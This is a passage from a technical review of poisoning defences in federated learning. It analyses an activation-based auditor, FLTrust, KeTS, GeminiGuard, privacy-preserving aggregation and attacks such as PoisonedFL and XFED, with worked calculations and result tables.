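The rate exceeds 25% only if the auditor flags at least 65% of the ventricular beats, and the model may still recognise many of them after brief local training. The rate also depends on the share of each class in the reference data. If ventricular beats made up only 5% of it, the rate would be about 19% and the server would accept the update. For the fourteen activities, where the threshold is 30%, the same calculation gives a rate of 26% with one missing class and 31% with two.

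A malicious client that relabels all its ventricular beats as normal produces a model with much the same fault as the hospital's. Both models misclassify the held-out ventricular beats, so both have a poisoned rate of about 32%, and any threshold that accepts the hospital's model also accepts the attacker's.

Calculating the poisoned rate separately for each class would help a little. The operator would see that the problem is confined to one class, which rules out random label flipping, and could then ask the hospital whether it treats patients in that class. But an attacker could say that it doesn't.

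### How mild the central tests were

The central tests removed only 40% to 50% of one class from each honest client. If a client starts with 1,000 examples of each of five classes, removing half of one class lowers that class's share of the data from 20% to 11%, which is still plenty to keep the model from forgetting it.

Other researchers have used much stronger skew. In most of their tests, Cao and colleagues gave half of each class's examples to one group of clients and spread the rest over the other groups. With ten equally large classes, a client has about nine times as many examples of its main class as of any other. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* includes a setting with three classes per client. In the two-class setting of Lyu and colleagues, each client lacks eight of ten classes, so the formula above gives an honest client a poisoned rate of 83%, and the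 server would reject every client.

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, ran a test like the central one, with three clients, one of them malicious. The clients trained random forests to detect attacks in network traffic. For each type of attack, 60% of the examples went to one client, but every client's data contained at least 10% attack traffic. When the malicious client flipped 60% of its labels, its accuracy on a shared test set fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the honest clients' accuracy stayed high. Muallem and colleagues suggest a server could identify attackers by such a drop.

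The guaranteed 10% makes detection look easier than it is. An honest client that had never recorded an attack would probably label all traffic harmless. If attacks made up a fifth of the test set, as they do of the full dataset, that client would score 80% accuracy, lower than the attacker's score.

### When the reference data is unrepresentative

Like a client's data, the reference dataset can be unusual, and then it affects how the server judges every client.

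Cao and colleagues tested this with FLTrust, which weights each client by how closely its update's direction matches that of an update the server computes from 100 trusted examples. They drew a growing share of those examples from a single class. At a share of 0.6, for instance, the server had 60 examples of one class and four or five of each of the others. The error rates were:

| Share from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, adaptive attack |
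|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (balanced) | 18% | 20% | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 20% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 27% | 6% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 68% | 8% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 90% | 11% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

The columns without an attack are the most informative here because every client is honest. On CIFAR-10, a share of 0.8 reduced the global model to guessing. Moderate skew did little harm until there were attackers. At a share of 0.6, the error was 21% without them and 68% with them. An operator who checks a reference dataset only when there are no attackers could therefore easily conclude that it is good enough.

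Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with the OC-SVM auditor. Skewed reference data would at least change how much each class counts toward the poisoned rate. If ventricular beats made up 60% of the held-out data, the hospital in the example would have a poisoned rate of $60 + 0.15 \times 40 = 66\%$.

A class can also be missing from the reference dataset, though Raza and colleagues assume this does not happen. A missing class affects an honest client less directly, because the audit samples include none from that class. But a hospital's model trained on a new heart condition may learn different filters, which changes its activations for familiar beats too. The model may also give familiar beats that resemble the new condition a lower probability of their true class. Whether these changes exceed the threshold depends on how much the condition changes the network.

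### A model still early in training

The server trains the reference model fully before the first round, while the clients' models may need hundreds of rounds to become accurate. Suppose the reference model gives the true class an average probability of 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and honest clients' models give it 0.5 after one round. That is nine standard deviations below the reference model's average, so an auditor that standardises its features would probably label nearly every audit sample abnormal.

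The server would then reject every client and have nothing to average. If it sends out the same global model again, the clients return models that are just as immature, and training never starts. The central tests could not reveal this problem because they needed only one round of training, whereas Cao and colleagues trained for 1,000 to 2,500 rounds.

FLTrust avoids the mismatch by starting from the current global model in every round. The server could approximate this without retraining every round. It could save copies of the reference model at several stages of its training, train an auditor for each, and use the auditor for the copy whose accuracy on the reference data is closest to the global model's.

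After many rounds, the global model may also become better than the reference model because it has learned from far more data. The auditor could then reject honest clients because they perform better than the reference model.

### How skew affects FLTrust, FLARE and GeminiGuard

Lyu and colleagues plotted honest and backdoored updates in two dimensions. The two groups were clearly separate with IID data, but when each client had only a few classes, the honest updates spread out towards the malicious ones. With IID data, the activations of two honest models were also usually closer to each other than to those of a malicious model, but label skew narrowed this gap.

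They then compared nine existing defences with their own, GeminiGuard. There were 100 clients, of which the server picked ten per round, and 20% were malicious. The measure was the attack success rate, the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the global model gives the attacker's chosen label, so lower is better. Averaged over five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Data | FLTrust | FLARE | GeminiGuard |
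|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 7% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Dirichlet label skew | 12% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Probability label skew | 9% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Two classes per client | 15% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Feature noise | 9% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Quantity skew | 15% | 18% | 0.6% |

FLTrust and FLARE, which both use trusted data, performed worse on every kind of non-IID data. FLTrust performed worst with two classes per client and with quantity skew, while FLARE performed fairly well with two classes per client but badly with Dirichlet skew. *FedGuard* (2025) also reports that defences based on trusted data become much less effective when data is highly non-IID.

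The figures for GeminiGuard are hard to believe as they stand. Without any attack, the CIFAR-10 model misclassified between 31% and 37% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 4% of images would get the attacker's label by ordinary mistake. The problem is plainer on the fourth dataset, where the task is to classify tweets as positive or negative. That model was wrong 21% to 29% of the time and there is only one wrong label, yet the reported attack success rates under GeminiGuard are about 1% or lower. The experimenters may have measured something other than the success rate they define, though the ranking of the defences could still be right.

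The attack success rate also measures only the poisoning that gets through, not how many honest clients the server rejects. Accuracy gives some indirect evidence of those rejections. Under three untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, GeminiGuard kept accuracy within 2 points of what plain averaging reached without an attack, so it probably did not throw away much useful data.

GeminiGuard examines both weights and activations. The server first describes each client by its weights and by their total similarity and distance to the other clients' weights. It then groups these descriptions with K-means and drops any client that is far from every group's centre. Because there can be several groups, honest clients with unusual data can survive this step if enough of them resemble one another, but a group of similar attackers can survive it too.

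The server then runs 50 auxiliary examples through the remaining models, records the activations at several layers and compares them between every pair of clients. FLARE does the same with a single layer. Clients whose activations are closer to the others' get more weight in the average. Lyu and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

Using three layers instead of one lowered the success rate of one attack from 2.2% to 0.8% when each client had data from only two classes. Raza and colleagues found no significant benefit from recording more layers, but their data was much less skewed.

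Lyu and colleagues also replaced the auxiliary data with a different dataset, using handwritten Japanese characters in place of clothing images, for example, and film reviews in place of tweets. The success rate never changed by more than about 0.3 points. GeminiGuard uses the inputs only to produce activations that it can compare between clients, but the auditor could not make the same swap because it needs the true class of each input and a reference model trained on the same task.

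### What rejecting an unusual client costs

Random false positives do little harm. If the server rejects each honest client in 5% of rounds at random, every client still contributes to 19 rounds out of 20 on average. But a hospital rejected because its data is unusual will have much the same data in the next round, so the server is likely to keep rejecting it.

Suppose ten hospitals have 10,000 heartbeats each, and 450 of the 500 examples of a rare class are at one specialist hospital. Rejecting that hospital removes 10% of all the data but 90% of the rare class. The global model then has only 50 examples of that class to learn from, although the hospitals joined the federation partly to get a model that recognises such cases.

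Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) point out in *KeTS* that an excluded client may hold most of the examples of some class. They argue that defences which compare clients with one another, or with the server's data, often mistake such honest outliers for attackers.

KeTS instead compares each client with its own past. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. In each round the server calculates

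$$d = (1 - S) + \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert$$

where $u_t$ and $u_{t-1}$ are the client's latest two updates and $S$ is the cosine of the angle between them. It then subtracts $0.1 \times d$ from the trust score. An honest hospital whose updates barely change, with $S = 0.95$ and a distance of 0.05, loses 0.01 per round. An attacker with $S = 0.3$ and a distance of 1.3 loses 0.2 and reaches zero after five rounds. If $S$ is negative, the score drops to zero at once, and a client with a score of zero can never take part again. In each round the server looks for a gap in the distribution of scores and averages only the clients above it.

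Gangwal and colleagues tested six attacks with 100 clients, 20% malicious, and Dirichlet label skew. On MNIST, KeTS kept accuracy above 82%, while plain averaging reached 84% without an attack. FLTrust needed more than 2,000 trusted examples to match KeTS, over three times as many as a typical client had.

The paper attributes FLTrust's weaker results partly to rejected honest clients, but it reports only the global model's accuracy, which also falls when poisoned updates get through. Slower learning is another possible explanation. FLTrust rescales every update to the length of the server's own. A client with 600 images, a batch size of 200 and five passes takes 15 training steps, while a server with 100 images and the same settings takes five. The server's update would usually be shorter, so the global model would learn more slowly. An accuracy of 84% is low for MNIST, which suggests that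 50 rounds were too few to finish training. In that case, slower learning alone would lower FLTrust's score. More trusted examples would speed up learning whether or not any honest client had been rejected.

Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that KeTS also classifies a client with consistently flipped labels as benign, and they suggest adding the median or the trimmed mean to deal with such clients. Either addition brings back the assumption that most clients are honest, along with the tendency to suppress unusual clients.

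### Softer decisions and better-matched models

Giving suspicious clients less weight instead of none can reduce the harm from wrongly suspecting an honest client. GeminiGuard gives a client with average distance $D$ from the others a weight proportional to $\exp(1/(D\tau))$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply weight falls with distance. With $\tau = 1$ and three clients at distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the weights are 42%, 42% and 16%, so the unusual client keeps about half of the one-third share it would have under equal weighting.

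The auditor could similarly lower a client's weight linearly from 1 at a poisoned rate of 25% to 0 at 50%. The hospital at 32% would keep 72% of its weight, but so would the attacker who relabels ventricular beats. The label swapper in the published heartbeat tests, at 47.7%, would keep 9%. Soft weights reduce the harm from false alarms and missed attacks, but they don't help the server tell the hospital from the attacker who relabels ventricular beats. Gangwal and colleagues add that weighting clients by trust, as FLTrust does, ignores how much data each client has.

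In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) have the server sort the updates into small random buckets and average each bucket before applying a robust rule. These averages differ less from one another than single updates do, so an honest outlier stands out less. But *Fixing by Mixing* shows that in the worst case each attacker lands in a different bucket. With ten clients, two attackers and buckets of two, the contaminated share rises from 20% of updates to 40% of buckets. If the auditor judged buckets instead of clients, rejecting a bucket could also discard an honest client's update.

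Clients can also help by keeping their models from forgetting the classes missing from their data. Guo and colleagues have each client add a penalty during training if its model's outputs for those classes drift from the global model's. In the hospital example, this should keep the probability of ventricular beats from collapsing and so lower the poisoned rate. This remedy seems the most promising of these because it removes the cause of the false positive without changing the threshold. But it works only if the global model has already learned the class, and Guo and colleagues did not test it with a poisoning detector.

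Synthetic reference data is less promising for rare cases. SafeFL derives its examples from early global models, which it builds from the largest group of similar clients. A specialist hospital outside that group contributes nothing to the synthetic examples, so its model may have a high loss on them even if the hospital is honest.

### New classes and changing data

The most direct remedy is to keep the reference dataset up to date. Raza and colleagues note that the maintainers of a public dataset can add validated examples and remove bad ones. After each substantial change, the server would have to retrain the reference model and the auditor, then recalculate the threshold.

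Public data on a new disease always arrives late. The first hospitals to treat the disease have the only examples, and their model updates are the most likely to look abnormal. Before the public data can include the disease, experts have to label enough cases and a hospital has to release its recordings, a step federated learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

Raza and colleagues admit that their method will not work if very different data or new classes keep emerging. Their examples are rare diseases, fast-changing viruses such as those that cause influenza and COVID, and intrusion detection, where attackers keep changing their behaviour. They consider the detector suitable only where classes are stable and typical examples change slowly, or where an active community can keep the public dataset up to date.

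Comparing clients with their own past updates does not solve this either. Gangwal and colleagues found that when an attacker stopped poisoning and began to send honest updates, the sudden change of direction reduced the attacker's KeTS trust score to zero. A hospital that replaces its scanners or begins to see a new disease could cause the same kind of change, and KeTS would exclude it permanently.

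## Computing cost and access to individual updates

Raza and colleagues state that their detector's running time grows in proportion to the number of clients $K$, or $O(K)$, which they call the lowest possible complexity. They list $O(Kd)$ or $O(K^2d)$ for earlier methods, where $d$ is the size of the model. They conclude that their detector suits networks of any size.

The claim is based on the number of audits, one per client, and assumes that each audit takes a fixed amount of computation. But an audit runs the client's model, and a larger model usually takes more computation to run. Even copying the client's parameters into the reference architecture takes $d$ steps, so any method that reads every update in full takes at least $Kd$ steps. The comparison is also uneven because it lists Zeno, which tests each client's gradient on a few labelled examples, as $O(Kd)$, although the auditor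 does the same kind of work on thousands of inputs.

### The cost of one audit

Written out, the number of multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition) in a round is about

$$K \times z \times (F + S \times m)$$

where $z$ is the number of audit samples per client, $F$ the cost of running one input through the network, $S$ the number of support vectors and $m$ the number of features in an audit sample. The last product is there because the auditor compares every audit sample with every support vector. Model size enters through $F$.

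Take a model with a million parameters, 10,000 audit samples, 5,000 support vectors and 2,000 features, and let one forward pass cost a million multiply-adds. One audit then costs

$$10{,}000 \times (10^6 + 5{,}000 \times 2{,}000) = 1.1 \times 10^{11}$$

and about 91% of this is the comparison with support vectors.

Krum, which scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours, has a worse formula but a much smaller bill. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, and each distance takes a million multiply-adds, so the total is about $5 \times 10^9$. Auditing the same 100 clients takes $1.1 \times 10^{13}$, or 2,200 times as much. Krum's cost grows with the square of $K$, so the audit does eventually become cheaper, when

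$$K \times 1.1 \times 10^{11} = \frac{K^2}{2} \times 10^6$$

which gives $K = 220{,}000$. Here $K$ counts only the clients in one round, and few federations would ever have that many.

The audit is still feasible. A processor that performs $10^{11}$ multiply-adds per second would need 1.1 seconds per client, or just under two minutes for 100 clients. Training on an example takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so a client that goes through 10,000 examples four times performs $1.2 \times 10^{11}$ multiply-adds, about as many as the server performs to audit that client.

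A million multiply-adds per forward pass is a low estimate for convolutional networks, because they apply each filter at many positions along the input. A layer with 32 filters of width 5 and 32 input channels has 5,120 weights, but performs 230,400 multiply-adds if it applies them at 45 positions. If the whole network had this ratio of multiply-adds to weights, one audit would take $5.5 \times 10^{11}$ multiply-adds, five times the figure above.

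### Making the audit cheaper

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer audit samples. With 1,000 instead of 10,000, the standard error of a 15% poisoned rate rises from 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points, which is tolerable. The reduction affects rare classes more, since a class that makes up 1% of the reference data would have only about ten audit samples.

Shorter features also reduce computation. For example, the server could average each activation map over blocks of ten positions, though it might then miss small local changes.

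A third option is to approximate the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel, there are random functions $\psi$ that turn a sample into a list of $D$ numbers such that $k(x, y) \approx \langle \psi(x), \psi(y)\rangle$. The auditor's score then becomes

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) \approx \Big\langle \sum_i \alpha_i\, \psi(x_i),\; \psi(x) \Big\rangle$$

The server computes the sum on the right once, which reduces the computation per audit sample from $S \times m$ to about $D \times m$. This introduces some error in the scores, which matters most for samples near the boundary.

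| Setting | Multiply-adds per client | Clients needed before the audit is cheaper than Krum |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ | 220,000 |
| 1,000 audit samples | $1.1 \times 10^{10}$ | 22,000 |
| 200 features | $2 \times 10^{10}$ | 40,000 |
| Approximate kernel, $D = 500$ | $2 \times 10^{10}$ | 40,000 |
| All three changes | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | 2,200 |

If a forward pass takes at least $d$ multiply-adds, the audit can require less computation than Krum only if there are more than twice as many clients as audit samples, however little computation the classifier needs. Detectors with a simpler test avoid the comparison with support vectors. For example, SafeFL, from *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, only calculates the loss of each client's model on its synthetic dataset.

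The formula leaves out the computation needed to build the detector. Training the reference model for 20 passes over 50,000 examples takes about $3 \times 10^{12}$ multiply-adds. Computing the kernel once for every pair of the resulting 50,000 audit samples takes another $2.5 \times 10^{12}$. Together, these steps take about as much computation as 50 audits, which is minor if the server does them once. Rebuilding the reference model and classifier every round to keep up with the global model would increase the computation for a round with 100 clients by about half.

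All of these figures are estimates, because Raza and colleagues describe the laptop and workstation they used but report no running times.

### What an update reveals about a client's data

Access is a harder problem than computing time. The auditor has to run each client's model, so the server needs that client's parameters. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that robust rules such as Krum, the trimmed mean and the median also typically assume access to raw or lightly processed updates. But those updates contain information about the clients' data, which the federation was supposed to keep private.

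In the simplest case the server can recover the data exactly. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes $\langle w, x\rangle + b$, and the client takes one training step on one example $x$. If $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output, then

$$\nabla_w \ell = \delta x, \qquad \nabla_b \ell = \delta$$

and dividing the first by the second gives $x$. For three heartbeat readings of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and $\delta = -0.5$, the server would receive $-0.1$, $-0.45$ and $-0.2$ for the weights and $-0.5$ for $b$, and could work out all three readings. Real clients train on many examples over many steps, so the server gets a mixture that is much harder to separate.

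*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of attack on updates. Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples, especially when there are few clients. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Property inference reveals a general feature of the data, such as the presence of a disease.

The auditor itself can reveal such a property. If nearly all of a hospital's unexpected abnormal audit samples come from ventricular beats, whoever runs the server can infer that the hospital probably has few or no patients with such beats.

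Differential privacy can limit leaks by adding calibrated noise during training, which puts a mathematical bound on how much information can get out. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), practical systems must often add such a mechanism because sending updates instead of data does not guarantee strict privacy. However, added Gaussian noise is one of the eight attacks that the auditor detected, so the auditor might also flag an honest client that adds noise for privacy, depending on how much it adds.

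### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates and gives the server only their sum. A common way to do this is with random masks that cancel. Take the three clients from the start, which send 1.0, 1.2 and −17.2. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Let the numbers be 40 for clients 1 and 2, 7 for clients 1 and 3, and −12 for clients 2 and 3:

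| Client | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +40 + 7 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −40 − 12 | −50.8 |
| 3 | −17.2 | −7 + 12 | −12.2 |
| Sum | −15.0 | 0 | −15.0 |

The server computes the correct sum, and so gets the attacker's average of −5, but it cannot identify which client sent −17.2. Real protocols must also handle clients that drop out before their masks cancel.

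A server could load the average into the reference architecture and audit the result. It might then detect that a round is poisoned, but it could not identify which participants to exclude.

Even with secure aggregation, a server can learn about individual clients by comparing sums over many rounds, according to work cited in *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025). For example, if ten hospitals take part in one round and nine of them in the next, the difference between the two sums gives a rough idea of the tenth hospital's update.

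### Checking updates without seeing them

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the server that a statement about its hidden update is true without revealing anything else. In Ma and colleagues' Armadillo protocol, each client proves that its update's length and largest entry are within set limits. This check would catch the −17.2, but it doesn't test what the model does, so a client that has swapped two labels passes if its update has a normal size.

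Even this simple check took a client about 1.1 seconds on a recent Apple processor for an update with roughly 1,000 numbers, and 15 seconds for one with 16,000. If the time keeps growing in proportion, an update with a million numbers would take about 15 minutes. In simulations with 1,000 clients, a complete aggregation with Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds, most of it spent waiting for messages, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for an earlier protocol with similar guarantees. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and assume that the server follows the protocol.

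*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more informative check. Each client compares its update with the server's and calculates its own FLTrust score. It then encrypts its weighted update and proves that it used the correct score. One server adds up the encrypted updates and another decrypts the total. With 19,000 parameters, a round took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds for a version that did all the calculations on encrypted data. With 304,000 parameters and only two clients, a ByzSFL round took 166 seconds.

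In their design, every client must receive the trusted dataset and the server's own update, so attackers get both. This does not necessarily make FLTrust ineffective, since Cao and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew the server's update. Privacy depends on the two servers not sharing what they have.

Kasyap and colleagues use several servers to run Krum, the trimmed mean or FLTrust on encrypted updates. Sorting encrypted numbers is slow, so each client multiplies its encrypted update by a shared, encrypted random number. The servers calculate with these masked updates and decrypt only the masked results. If the random number is 7, squared distances grow by a factor of 49, and Krum scores of 0.02 and 15.21 become 0.98 and 745.29. The servers can still rank the scores and learn the ratio between them, but not their true size. The updates stay private unless all the servers collude.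 The method is up to 10 times faster than ELSA and up to 100 times faster than Prio, two earlier systems that also divide trust among servers. *SRFed* (2026) works without a third party by projecting and clustering encrypted updates layer by layer, but clustering again raises the problem of deciding which group is honest.

None of these systems audits activations, and doing so would take much more computation. Encrypted computation is fairly efficient for additions and multiplications but slow for comparisons and other nonlinear steps. An audit has nonlinear steps in most layers of the network and another for every support vector. The audit takes 2,200 times as much computation as Krum, which hardly matters on unencrypted data but becomes a serious obstacle when encryption slows every operation.

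### Testing groups of clients

Group testing is easier to combine with the auditor. It comes from medicine, where a laboratory can pool several people's samples and test them together. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) places clients in overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each group, so the server receives only group totals. In one of the paper's examples, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If both groups test positive and there is only one attacker, it must be client 2.

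The experiments had 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four. Every combination of the group totals involves at least four clients, so each client has the same privacy as under secure aggregation with four participants. The single testing round during training needed about twice the usual communication.

On CIFAR-10, five of the clients labelled horses as deer. The global model mistook 38% of horses for deer without a defence, and 5% with one version of FedGT. But in skin lesion classification with non-IID client data, the same version excluded too many honest clients. With five attackers, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) was 55%, compared with 60% when the server excluded nobody.

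Xhemrishi and colleagues tested the groups on a small validation dataset, but their method works with any test, so the server could run the auditor on each group's average model. This would take eight audits instead of 15. The server would have to recalculate the threshold, and averaging a poisoned model with three honest ones might hide a small label swap.

Group testing also brings back a limit on the number of attackers. The eight groups were designed for at most five attackers, and even then there is up to a 20% chance that the server has no group free of them. Group testing therefore improves privacy but loses part of the auditor's main advantage.

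### What a trusted third party can and cannot solve

The trusted third party in Raza's thesis protects the preparation of the detector but not the clients' privacy, because the server still receives every client's parameters.

The third party could run the audits itself and send the server only the average of the accepted updates. This would hide individual updates from the server, but the third party would have all of them, and so could anyone who broke into its systems. Raza and colleagues also allow the third party to be an isolated component rather than an outside organisation. A secure hardware enclave, which keeps data hidden from the computer's owner, could serve as this component at close to normal speed, but the clients would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

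Splitting the work between servers avoids having to trust a single organisation with everything. Fan and colleagues think that independent operators, contracts and audits can prevent collusion. Ma and colleagues are more sceptical because one organisation usually runs the training, and truly separate servers are costly to set up. Separate servers seem more realistic for a group of hospitals, which are already independent of one another, than for a company that trains a model on its customers' phones.

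Preparing the detector elsewhere also does not stop a dishonest server from ignoring the auditor's results or changing the average. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) address this by having the server publish a zero-knowledge proof that it filtered and averaged the updates correctly. The server still sees the updates, but other parties can check its work without seeing them.

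For 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, creating the proof takes an estimated 108 seconds and verifying it takes 9 seconds. For 1,000 clients and a million parameters, the estimates are 30 minutes to create the proof and 14 minutes to verify it. The method uses a simple filter, which compares each update's direction with that of the average, because the sorting and pairwise distances in rules like the median and Krum take a lot of computation to prove.

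In the example above, an audit takes about 110,000 times as many multiply-adds per client as comparing one update with the average. At the rate Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate for their largest case, proving a single audit would take more than two days. Proof systems built for neural networks might be much faster, but for now clients would mostly have to trust that the server followed the auditor's results.

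## Poisoned updates the detector can miss

The published tests use much weaker attackers than the threat model assumes, as Raza and colleagues acknowledge. In the threat model, attackers may work together and adapt to the detector's verdicts. None of the eight attacks tested takes the detector into account. For example, a client that reverses the signs of its parameters does so whether or not the server has a detector.

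An attacker who has the auditor and the reference data can calculate the poisoned rate of each update without the server's verdicts, and send only updates that will pass. A test that matched the threat model would therefore measure how much damage an update can do while its poisoned rate stays below the threshold. The operator can make the attacker's calculation less exact by keeping the held-out inputs secret and changing them between rounds. But if the inputs come from a public dataset, an attacker can train a similar auditor on the same data and get a good estimate.

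### Backdoors and clean reference inputs

A clean reference dataset normally contains no inputs with a backdoor's trigger, so the auditor tests the model only on inputs where the attacker wants it to behave normally. Raza and colleagues argue that a model that behaves like the reference model is probably free of poisoning, and at least does not make the global model perform worse. But a backdoor can leave performance on ordinary inputs intact, so the second claim does not rule one out.

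Backdoor tests by Cao and colleagues show that an attack can succeed without raising a model's overall error. On unevenly divided MNIST digits, the error with plain averaging was 4% without an attack and 2% with one, while the backdoor worked on every targeted input. On CIFAR-10 with median aggregation, the error was 25% with or without the attack, and the backdoor worked on 96% of targeted inputs. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, however, the same attack raised the error to 90%, so ordinary accuracy can expose some backdoor attacks.

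A model's activations can reveal more than its accuracy does, and those of malicious models usually stood out in Lyu and colleagues' tests with IID data. But the researchers compared clients that had started the round from the same global model. Small differences are easier to notice that way than when clients are compared with a separately trained reference model.

The auditor also has the advantage of examining each client's model before averaging. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, attackers multiplied their changes by the number of clients, usually 100, so that averaging would not dilute the backdoor. A model that has moved so far from the global model will probably behave strangely on clean inputs too. Without this scaling, one backdoored update makes up 1% of the average among 100 clients but a third among three hospitals, so a single attacker among three has much less need to scale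 it up.

If the trigger is a natural feature, some reference inputs may contain it, but this helps only if the feature is common. Suppose 1% of the held-out heartbeats have it and the auditor flags them all, along with its usual 15% of the rest. The poisoned rate is then

$$1 + 0.15 \times 99 = 15.85\%$$

which is far below the 25% threshold.

### Small changes from many clients

The server checks each update separately, regardless of how many other clients send similar ones. If attackers relabel a class that makes up only 5% of the held-out heartbeats, each attacker's poisoned rate stays at about 19%, which is below the threshold.

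If ten hospitals have equal numbers of these heartbeats and one is malicious, 10% of the examples have the wrong label, and the global model will probably still learn the right one. With six malicious hospitals, 60% of the examples are wrong, and it will probably learn the wrong label. The auditor accepts all ten updates in both cases. The damage depends on the number of attackers, which the detector does not take into account. Raza and colleagues expect a single attacker to struggle with such small changes, but think that many coordinated clients might succeed.

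Small changes can also build up over time. Take a single parameter whose correct value is 0, and suppose that honest training removes a share $r$ of any error in each round. Attackers make up a share $a$ of the clients, and the auditor tolerates a shift of $\delta$ from the reference model. If the server rebuilds the reference model from the current global model every round, the attackers can add a shift of $\delta$ to whatever error is already there. The error settles at

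$$e = \frac{a\,\delta}{r}$$

If the reference model is fixed at the correct value, the attackers can never send more than $\delta$, and the error settles at

$$e = \frac{a\,\delta}{a + r - a r}$$

With $\delta = 0.3$ and $r = 0.1$, the results are:

| Attackers among ten clients | Reference model rebuilt every round | Fixed reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 2.40 | 0.29 |

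With a fixed reference model, the error never exceeds the shift that the auditor tolerates in a single update. Rebuilding the reference model keeps it current with honest training but removes this limit. The numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the auditor judges a network's behaviour rather than single parameters.

An operator could add a second defence by taking the median of the accepted updates instead of their average. That would limit the effect of a few colluding clients, but it would again require an honest majority.

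### Changes after the recorded layer

If an attacker changes only the layers after the convolutional ones, the change can show only in the recorded probability of the true class. Without rescaling, that probability can add at most 1 to the squared distance from any training sample. With a Gaussian kernel of width $s$, the audit sample's similarity score then keeps at least a fraction

$$e^{-1/s^2}$$

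of its earlier value. If $s^2 = 720$, about the squared distance that the activations contributed in the earlier scaling example, the score falls by at most 0.14%. The auditor would change its label only for audit samples that were already almost on the boundary.

The published tests do not show how well the auditor detects such changes, because none of the eight attacks was limited to the last layers. The auditor did detect label swapping, but a client that trains on swapped labels normally changes its convolutional filters as well as its output layers. The lack of such attacks also weakens the finding by Raza and colleagues that recording more layers brought no significant improvement, since extra layers are unlikely to help much when an attack changes the whole network.

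Standardising the features and checking accuracy separately for each class would both help detect label swaps, but neither would reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the reference data.

### PoisonedFL and XFED

Nobody appears to have published an attack designed for the OC-SVM auditor. The closest evidence comes from attacks meant to evade other defences when the attacker doesn't know which one the server uses.

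Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, observed that the malicious updates in earlier attacks partly cancel out across rounds. In one attack, more than 35% of the malicious changes reversed direction from one round to the next. Their attack, PoisonedFL, pushes the global model in one randomly chosen direction in every round and makes its updates smaller if they seem to have no effect. The attacker doesn't need any honest client's data or updates.

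The test used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so about 17% of all clients were malicious. The server picked 10% of the clients in each round. Across five datasets and nine ways of combining updates (eight defences and plain averaging), the error rose by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 cases, the global model performed close to random guessing or worse.

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes the need for attackers to communicate. Each compromised client first trains honestly, then shifts its model in a harmful direction by an amount based on how much the global model usually changes between rounds. This fits the threat model of Raza and colleagues, which includes attackers who train on good data and then alter the parameters. With 20% of clients malicious, Mouri and colleagues report that XFED got past eight defences and that only FLTrust withstood it.

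They also repeated PoisonedFL, with very different results. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack cost on MNIST:

| Defence | PoisonedFL, original test | PoisonedFL, repeated for *XFED* | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 88 | 84 | 81 |
| Median | 82 | 8 | 12 |
| Trimmed mean | 87 | 14 | 15 |
| Multi-Krum | 73 | 5 | 13 |
| FLAME | 86 | 4 | 79 |
| FLTrust | 85 | 7 | 7 |

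Training length may explain part of the disagreement. PoisonedFL relies on effects that build up, and the original MNIST test ran for more than 1,500 rounds. Mouri and colleagues trained for far fewer in at least some tests, such as 250 on Fashion-MNIST. They also mostly used IID data and had every client take part in every round. Neither paper alone is enough to judge whether FLTrust is broken or safe.

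"Bypassed" also covers a wide range of outcomes. Under XFED, FLAME lost 44 to 79 points across eight set-ups, while Multi-Krum lost 10 to 22 and FLTrust lost 2 to 9.

None of the defences in either paper records activations or uses a separately trained reference model. FLTrust uses its trusted data to evaluate updates, not activations. A fixed auditor might do better against PoisonedFL, because a global model that misclassifies almost everything cannot behave like a clean reference model. But if enough poisoned updates got through to damage the global model, the auditor might reject honest clients too, since they start each round from the damaged model. Training could then stop, which would also help an attacker who wants to disrupt the federation.

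### Adaptive tests of related defences

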